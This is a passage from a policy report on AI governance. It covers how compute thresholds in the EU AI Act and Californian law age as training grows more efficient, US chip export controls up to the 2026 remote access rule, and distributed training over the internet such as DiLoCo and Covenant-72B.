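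| Main duties | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure weights | Publish a safety plan and risk summaries, report incidents | Publish a safety plan and risk summaries, report incidents | Report training runs, security measures and test results |
| Highest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the order itself |
| Who can change the threshold | European Commission | State legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Probably the state legislature | Secretary of Commerce |

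### How a fixed threshold ages

If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor g each year, an ability that takes C₀ today will take

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. The table starts from an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the Californian threshold. It uses the rate that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training, rounded to three, Epoch AI's best guess of ten and the MIRI average of 60.

| Fall in compute per year | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Compute needed after three years |
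|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years | 10²³ FLOP |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The highest rate can hardly last for three years. If it did, matching a model from today's frontier would take only about 1/700 of GPT-3's training compute. But even at the lowest rate, a model trained today with just enough compute for California's law to cover it could be matched in 2.1 years with a tenth of the compute, and the law would not cover the new model.

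In Europe too, within six months of the Act's adoption, a model below the compute threshold outperformed one above it on several tests. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the threshold in training, while DeepSeek-V3, the stronger model on those tests, used about a third of it. The difference was mostly due to DeepSeek's design rather than to progress over time, but the legal effect is the same. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training fell 3% short of the European threshold, and its reinforcement learning probably puts it over. It is still far below the Californian threshold, though DeepSeek says it is only months behind the frontier.

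A fixed threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models over time. At two dollars per chip-hour and the speed Meta achieved, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and a run of 10²⁶ about $139 million. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, these costs fall to about $2.6 million and $26 million in five years. Many more companies could then afford a run above the threshold, including some whose models are far behind the frontier and no more dangerous than those already available for download. The estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra is already 94 times the European threshold.

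These two problems call for opposite corrections. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to pre-train frontier models grows by a factor of four to five each year. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to rise to about 2 × 10²⁷ within two years to keep covering only the leading developers. It would have to fall to about 10²⁵, even at the threefold rate, to keep covering models of the same ability. The higher figure is about 180 times the lower one, so lawmakers have to decide whether to regulate only the leading developers or everyone whose models reach a given level of ability.

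California's law targets the leading developers, and from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on updating the definitions so that they apply to models and developers "at the frontier". According to the law's preamble, models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and further legislation may be needed then. The European Commission has more freedom, since it can change the threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware and can designate an individual model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users.

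Adding a cost condition is another way to spare ordinary developers. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues describe in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. At the prices above, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost less than $100 million after about a year, and the bill would no longer have covered it. A cost condition therefore automatically reduces the burden on followers, but it also exempts capable models sooner.

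### What training compute fails to measure

Lawmakers could account for better pre-training methods by periodically revising the threshold. Epoch AI, in an essay with policy writers at Google DeepMind, argues that this is not enough because training itself has changed. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a more capable model. Epoch AI gives three reasons not to rely on that relationship now.

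Some training operations add much more ability than others. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1, which was probably the same model with additional training in reasoning, scored 77% when it reasoned at length. On difficult mathematics problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI guesses that the additional training took less than a tenth of the compute used for pre-training, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have barely changed the scores. A developer could therefore pre-train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, use another tenth of that to train it in reasoning, and get a much stronger model while remaining just below the European threshold.

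Some of o1's gain came from doing more computation for each answer rather than from training. This objection may also weaken as reinforcement learning uses more compute. Epoch AI reported that the compute spent on reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If reinforcement learning becomes a large part of total training compute, and developers count it, more models will cross the thresholds.

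The usual count also leaves out some of the compute that makes a model capable. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, but the count excludes the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Developers also use models to write training text, which for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. The EU counts the compute used to generate this text, but Biden's order did not. The usual count also excludes compute for reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

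Epoch AI's remaining objection is that a model can do more with a web browser, a place to run code or more time to think, and none of these adds to its training compute. Ansari points out that neither the European threshold nor the former federal one counts inference compute. An ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but there is a real trade-off between using more compute once, in training, and using more on every question. Using more on every question suits a small group with a few dangerous questions better than a company that serves the public.

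Adding inference compute to the threshold wouldn't work, because a developer can't know in advance how long other people will run its model. Regulators could instead monitor how people use models. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that commercial providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. But the assessment covers models hosted by large companies. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own server can avoid most of these measures and can fine-tune the model to remove its built-in safeguards.

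### Compute as a first filter

Pistillo and colleagues, who include Lennart Heim of the American research organisation RAND, accept that training compute is an imprecise measure of danger, but defend it as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", which regulators would update regularly. A developer can estimate training compute before training, and an inspector can verify it afterwards. Large amounts are expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. A regulator could use the threshold to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what their developers must do.

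Epoch AI agrees with much of this. It expects new abilities to keep appearing first in the models with the most training compute, and it recommends combining thresholds with tests, or regulating companies instead of individual models. The $500 million revenue condition in California and New York is a step towards regulating companies.

The defence is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because the developer of such a model pays for some tests and the results show that it needs no further restrictions. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model below the threshold is never tested. A lower threshold would miss fewer dangerous models but require more testing. Since testing usually costs far less than training, a threshold meant as a filter should probably be low, and the European figure suits that purpose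 better than the Californian one.

### The voluntary American review

In 2026, the US federal government tried selecting models by their abilities instead of their training compute. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

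This approach avoids the ageing problem, since a model that is good enough at hacking qualifies however little compute its training took. But developers can decline to take part. The tests also cover only cyber abilities, so a model wouldn't qualify for being able to help someone design a biological weapon.

The review is difficult to judge in more detail because the White House has kept the framework secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that officials had finalised it in August. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement between the two sides.

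*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy who said the White House review would not apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes a narrower exemption, for open-weight models made by American companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the framework, and that a coalition from the political left and right wants the framework published.

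One argument for the exemption is that open-weight models have been less capable than the best hosted ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note. But if open-weight models are only months behind, an ability that leads to a review of a hosted model could soon appear in an unreviewed open-weight model. Review before release also matters most for the exempt models, because their developers cannot recall them afterwards.

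### Whom the rules reach

These rules require a small number of companies to look for dangers, record what they find and, in some cases, report it to the government. None of them limits how much compute anyone may use for training or makes a developer get permission to train. The rules can give early warning of an ability that will later spread, but they do not make it harder for followers to reach it.

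The rules have little effect on someone who starts from another developer's weights. SB 53 counts the original training run when deciding whether a model is a frontier model, but a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A group that downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards with little compute therefore appears to have no duties under the law. A company that trains its own model above the threshold but has less than $500 million in revenue has duties but does not face the civil penalty.

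A larger gap is that these laws are hard to enforce against foreign developers. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so a Chinese developer that sells to European customers has a reason to comply. A developer with no business or assets in the EU can ignore a fine, and Europeans may still be able to download its model weights from elsewhere. American states have the same difficulty.

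Biden's order tried to reach foreign developers through the companies that rent out computing power. It told the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Such rules, like restrictions on chip sales, can reach a foreign developer only while it depends on American suppliers.

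## American chip export controls up to the remote access rule of 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Laws with compute thresholds impose duties on developers who train powerful models, whereas chip controls are meant to keep some developers from training such models at all. The controls depend on the developer's country, so a laboratory in Canada can buy chips that a Chinese one cannot.

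The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, issues the rules. Anyone who wants to send a controlled chip to a restricted country or company must ask BIS for a licence, which it may refuse.

### Why chips are easier to control than other inputs

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, rate the inputs to training, and the finished model, on four properties that matter to a regulator:

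| | Chips | Data | Methods | Skilled people | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Easy to withhold | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Easy to count | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large collections of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. Whoever holds the chips can also cut off a user's access to them. A published method is much harder to control because it is easy to copy, and Sastry and colleagues recall that the American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Chips also have known speeds, so an inspector who counts them can estimate how large a model their owner could train. The inspector has no comparable way to measure a research team's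 talent.

Governments can intervene at several points in the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the chips and had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. TSMC manufactures the chips in Taiwan with ASML's lithography machines. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so no rival can quickly produce a substitute. Cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, buy many of the chips and rent them out. American export rules also cover foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, so Washington can restrict chips made in Taiwan.

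An operator could hide a data centre by building it underground or inside another industrial site. Even an inspector who finds it can't tell from the outside whether its chips are training a model.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The controls of 7 October 2022 blocked chip designers, including the American rivals Nvidia and AMD, from selling their best AI chips to China, according to *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington. The controls also restricted the machines and software China would need to make such chips itself. They did not cover consumer chips, such as those for video games.

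BIS needed a way to decide which chips were advanced. It multiplied a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = T × L

Total processing performance (TPP), a name BIS adopted in 2023, is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's A100, the chip that preceded the H100, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992. The H100's is about 15,800.

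The 2022 rule restricted a chip if it both scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia could therefore keep selling fast chips to China if it slowed their connections. One was the H800, on which DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that BIS overrated connection speed as an obstacle and underrated what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. Sellers could also understate a chip's connection speed or make it adjustable after the sale.

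BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the controls, effective 17 November 2023. The new rule dropped connection speed as a criterion, as the consultancy Access Partnership's *Access Alert* notes, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. BIS also introduced performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have divided one large processor into several small ones, each below the 4,800 limit, and sold them as a set.

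The 2023 rule also applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. A later policy change left this requirement in doubt, so BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it still stood, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the sale of H200s

That change of policy began with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers, and would have restricted exports of some model weights. Industry and several allied governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's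 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip, with a TPP of about 2,400, to stay within the 2023 limits. The US government began requiring a licence to sell it to China in April 2025, then agreed a few months later to let sales resume.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, eligible for case-by-case review. The policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so its TPP is more than three times the limit set in 2022. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000 and does not qualify.

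ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions the seller must meet. The chips may not go to military or weapons-related users. The buyer must explain how it will keep such users from reaching the chips remotely, and the seller must list the intended remote customers in China and certain other countries. The total TPP of the exported chips may not exceed half the total that customers in the United States have received for use there. A Chinese industry that received half as much computing power as the American one would not be very far behind, although American developers can also buy Blackwell chips.

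### The remote access rule

These rules covered the sale of chips but not their rental. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent thousands in a foreign data centre. Some companies did this early on. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company under American restrictions, used A100s through cloud providers and other third parties.

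BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this gap. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public comments on it. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported on it in advance, citing two people familiar with the process.

Anyone who exports the chips, sends them on to another country or transfers them within a foreign country must get a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea.

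A data centre that acquires chips for other customers and later starts serving a restricted company also needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving one have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will consider each application on its merits. The rule covers training and running models, but exempts the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

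Under a separate requirement, advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS sees a high risk that buyers in these countries will pass chips on. American-owned companies are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. BIS also threatens measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

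The threshold for significant computing power is a total TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. At the speed Meta achieved when it trained Llama 3, 760 H100s perform about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, roughly the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final run in about five months, but a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take almost a century.

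The rule therefore does much more to keep Chinese developers from training frontier models than to keep them from training capable ones. Its threshold will also become outdated in the same way as those in the AI Act and SB 53. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, in three years those 760 chips, running for a year, could train a model with an ability that takes 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today.

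BIS counts chips together if they are in one data centre or in several networked to work as a whole. A developer might therefore try to rent fewer chips from each of several unconnected operators, but it would then have to train across all of those sites. The rule also does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because those chips have never been exported. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would address this by letting BIS regulate remote use. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate and the president would still have to approve it.

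### Smuggling and the allegations about Nvidia

Chips have also reached China through intermediaries. In its update on the controls, CSIS mentions accusations that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought banned components this way. It also cites the Center for a New American Security, another Washington research organisation, as saying that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory has been able to get around its blacklisting.

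The largest recent allegations concern Nvidia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang of the Chinese company Megaspeed helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The Information alleges that her ties to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, made possible more than $7 billion in chip sales to China. These press allegations concern the value of deals and do not establish how many chips entered China or whether Nvidia broke the law.

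The amounts would matter a great deal if the allegations were true. At an assumed price of $35,000 per chip, $7 billion would buy 200,000 chips, about a hundred times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. If they were H100s in a single cluster, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. Part of the money probably went to servers and networking, so the actual number of chips would be lower, but even 20,000 would be enough for several large training runs a year.

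Smuggling on this scale would help large Chinese companies most, because a small group needs only a few hundred chips to train a modest model and could rent them without breaking any rule.

### How much time the controls buy

The case for the controls is that compute is important at the frontier, both for training and for the experiments that lead to better methods. If the controls reduce a developer's compute by a factor of R, the formula for a follower's wait, t = log R / log g, roughly estimates the delay.

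| Reduction in compute | Delay if costs fall 3 times a year | Delay if costs fall 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 4 months |
| 5 times | 18 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 12 months |

The actual delays are probably longer than these, since no developer can use every new method at once. Fast progress in methods also weakens chip controls. In the table, the same shortage of chips delays a developer half as long when costs fall tenfold a year as when they fall threefold.

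Reports from China suggest similar delays. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, one of China's leading developers, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Z.ai had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November, but one of the sources said the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could lag their competitors by up to nine months. Cutting compute by a factor of five or six would produce a nine-month lag if costs fell tenfold a year.

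This evidence calls for caution because the sources are anonymous and Moonshot's estimate is a forecast that assumes a complete loss of access, whereas BIS may still grant licences. The effect of the chip rules is also hard to separate from that of other measures. Part of GLM-5.5's delay came from American companies' efforts to stop others from training on their models' answers, and those efforts had begun to work before the rule took effect.

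Rental prices may also reflect the rule. Renting Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell chip, cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and 7% less in November, while data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. If the rule contributed to the fall, it has made training slightly cheaper for everyone it does not cover. This side effect is minor for a policy directed at China, but unwelcome to anyone trying to limit how many developers can train powerful models.

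### Efficiency and Chinese-made chips

Critics argue that chip shortages push Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, which other developers can then copy. DeepSeek's scheduling technique, for example, compensated for the H800's slow connections. On 23 November 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. If Chinese developers publish such methods, American controls could indirectly make it easier for everyone to train powerful models.

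This argument is partly right but easy to overstate. The controls probably influenced which methods Chinese developers worked on more than whether they looked for ways to save compute. A developer with plenty of chips also wants to save compute, because it can put the savings into a better model. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design would have been just as useful with unrestricted chips, though its scheduling technique is less useful to a developer with faster connections.

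The other objection is that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. In September 2023, the Chinese company Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. (A smaller number indicates a more advanced manufacturing process.) The American controls were supposed to hold China at 14 or 16 nanometres, according to CSIS. A phone chip does not prove that a company can make AI chips in large numbers, but this one showed that restrictions on manufacturing equipment had not stopped progress.

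Sastry and colleagues report disagreement about whether the controls caused this progress. Some commentators think the United States acted too early and should have kept China dependent on foreign suppliers for longer. Others point out that China was working towards independence well before October 2022. China has also retaliated by restricting exports of raw materials for chipmaking.

Selling H200s to China might weaken its incentive to develop alternatives, but it immediately gives Chinese developers more compute. If China will have a competitive chip industry within a few years whatever the United States does, refusing to sell gains some time and loses little. If China could remain dependent on American chips for much longer, selling it somewhat weaker chips preserves the United States' ability to cut off supplies at a more dangerous moment. The first possibility seems more likely, because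 China had strong reasons to build its own industry before the controls existed.

### Location checks and customer checks

Two proposed supplements would make the controls harder to evade. Location checks would help to detect smuggled chips. In one version, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. The server measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres per millisecond, a chip that replies after t milliseconds can be at most

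d = 150 × t

kilometres away. The factor is 150 because the message has to travel in both directions. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be on the Chinese mainland. A late reply proves nothing, as the network may simply be slow. The check also fails if somebody extracts the key and uses it to answer from another place.

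Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it. "Know your customer" checks by cloud providers, named after similar duties for banks, are meant to identify the user. Sastry and colleagues propose that providers verify their customers' identities and report very large uses of compute to regulators. Under the new BIS rule, exporters and data centres are already expected to investigate whether a customer has a restricted owner. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* predicts closer checks on foreign customers if that bill becomes law.

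Customer checks could reach further than export rules because they can apply to large users of any nationality, in any country. A regulator could use them to find developers preparing large training runs. But a customer can hide its identity behind a shell company or divide its work between providers, and a small training run would not stand out. Sastry and colleagues also warn that reporting on customers could invade their privacy and that the information collected could attract spies.

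### The defence bill

Congress may soon turn location checks into law and tighten the limits on sales. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill. The Chinese government denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October, the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The negotiated text followed on 8 December (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*).

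The House defense bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which would limit exports of chips and chipmaking machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The Chip Security Act, as first introduced in 2025, would require controlled chips to have a way to verify their location. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

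A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H200. If H200s remained available, a Chinese company with enough money and electricity could largely make up for the ban by buying more of them.

The text was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to both chambers for final votes, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days.

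## Training runs spread across the internet

Training a powerful model normally requires thousands of chips in one place, which is when chip controls are easiest to enforce. But since 2023, researchers have found ways to train a single model at several distant sites with much slower connections between them. A few small companies have used these methods to train models over the ordinary internet.

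### Why training normally needs one site

In a large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. Each group processes its own share of the data and calculates an adjustment to every weight. The groups then average their adjustments and apply the result, which keeps all the copies identical. They repeat this at every training step, so the chips have to update each other several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains.

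Fast cables inside a data centre can carry this traffic, but the internet can't. Suppose a model has 72 billion parameters and the software stores each adjustment as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. One full update is then

72 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 144 gigabytes = 1,152 gigabits.

Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes, and a run has many thousands of steps. Home connections are slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way, at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, would take 5,000 years.

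### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method from Google DeepMind that makes the exchanges much rarer. Each of k sites starts with the same weights, θ, and trains alone on its own data for H steps. Site i finishes with slightly different weights, θᵢ. The sites then share only the overall change and average it:

Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

The software uses Δ to move the shared weights in the direction that the sites moved on average. It also adds some of the movement from earlier rounds, which gave better results than plain averaging. Every site then receives the new weights, and the next round begins.

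In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues tested this with eight sites, a 150-million-parameter model and an exchange every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while ordinary training with the same amount of compute and an exchange at every step reached 15.30. Less frequent exchanges did reduce quality somewhat, with perplexity 2.9% higher when sites exchanged every 1,000 steps than when they exchanged every 50. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an open-source replication, also nearly matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication. But these models were tiny, and the largest in the original experiments had 400 million parameters.

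The original DiLoCo also makes every site wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, removes the wait. It divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one fragment at each step while training continues. A central program combines the fragments from whichever sites are ready, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. The team simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year. Split into eight separate groups of chips, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can drop broken chips and continue. Models of up to nine billion parameters trained this way did about as well on tests as conventionally trained ones.

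*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google has also tried the method between real data centres, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of two to five gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation over the same distances.

Large companies want such methods mainly because it is difficult to supply several gigawatts of electricity to one place. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes how networking companies are preparing to link data centres in different regions. According to Lockwood's *multicluster training*, OpenAI has already trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, from Epoch AI, finds that a ten-gigawatt run across a dozen sites would be feasible, though Epoch AI expects developers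 to build multi-gigawatt sites first. This kind of distributed training doesn't pose much of a problem for regulators, because each site would still be enormous and one well-known company would probably control them all. Pooling many small sites over the internet would be harder to supervise.

### Compressing what the sites send

The largest public attempt at such pooling is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that the company Covenant AI presented in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants trained alone for 30 steps at a time and then compressed their updates with SparseLoCo, a method introduced in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025).

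SparseLoCo divides an update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeps only the 64 largest in each. It rounds each of these to two bits and uses another 12 bits to record its position. A block therefore takes 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, while the usual 32-bit format takes 131,072 bits, or 146 times as much. The software stores what it left out and adds most of it to the next update, so small adjustments are delayed but rarely lost.

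Covenant AI's updates were about two gigabytes each, and sending one over the one-gigabit connection would take about 16 seconds. Its compression factor of 146 is measured from 32-bit numbers, which take twice as much space as the 16-bit numbers in the example. Shrinking the example's 144 gigabytes by the same factor would leave about one gigabyte, which would take about 8 seconds to send.

The amount of data per step and the average number of participants imply that the run had roughly 164,000 steps. The table shows how long one participant would spend just sending updates over a one-gigabit connection.

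| | Exchanges | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, uncompressed | 164,000 | 19 minutes | 6 years |
| Every 30 steps, uncompressed | 5,500 | 19 minutes | 73 days |
| Every 30 steps, compressed | 5,500 | 16 seconds | 1 day |

Each exchange took about 70 seconds, including the time to prepare updates, download those of the other participants and combine them all. The chips trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, so they were busy about 94.5% of the time. Slow connections were therefore no longer a serious obstacle for a model of this size.

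### The public projects

In December 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a model it had trained with DiLoCo on up to 112 H100s at 14 locations. The chips computed for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates.

For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that followed in 2025, Prime Intellect took an existing open-weight model, QwQ-32B, and improved its reasoning with reinforcement learning instead of pre-training a new model. Reinforcement learning of this kind is easier to distribute than pre-training because most of the work is generating attempts at problems. A computer can do that with a slightly outdated copy of the model and then send back only text. More than 800 machines contributed. At the launch, Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 409* that a success would further change the number of potential players in advanced AI. Prime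 Intellect went back to a single cluster for its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3.

Covenant AI let anyone with suitable hardware join its run. At least 70 participants joined at some point, and about 17 on average contributed to each round. Each needed at least eight B200 GPUs, far more than a hobbyist has at home. To guard against useless or harmful updates, the company used a program called Gauntlet, which checked on small samples of data whether an update improved the model's predictions. Gauntlet ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power.

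The table compares Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally, with three models trained over the internet. Its compute figures come from the 6ND rule. MMLU is an older, easier version of MMLU-Pro. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 |
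| Consilience (first run) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B is the first of these internet-trained models to do well on this test. It did worse than Llama 2 70B on some other tests, including ones of common sense. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

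The comparison with Llama 2 is less favorable to Covenant AI than it first appears. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a developer in early 2026 should have been able to match a model from mid-2023 with about a twentieth of its compute, but Covenant AI used more than half as much as Llama 2. Some of the difference may come from distributing the run, but the company also chose a dense design and trained mostly on filtered web text, whereas leading developers now use mixture-of-experts designs and much more elaborate data. The company still lacked much of a leading developer's know-how, even though distributed training gave it access to chips.

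### The distance to the frontier

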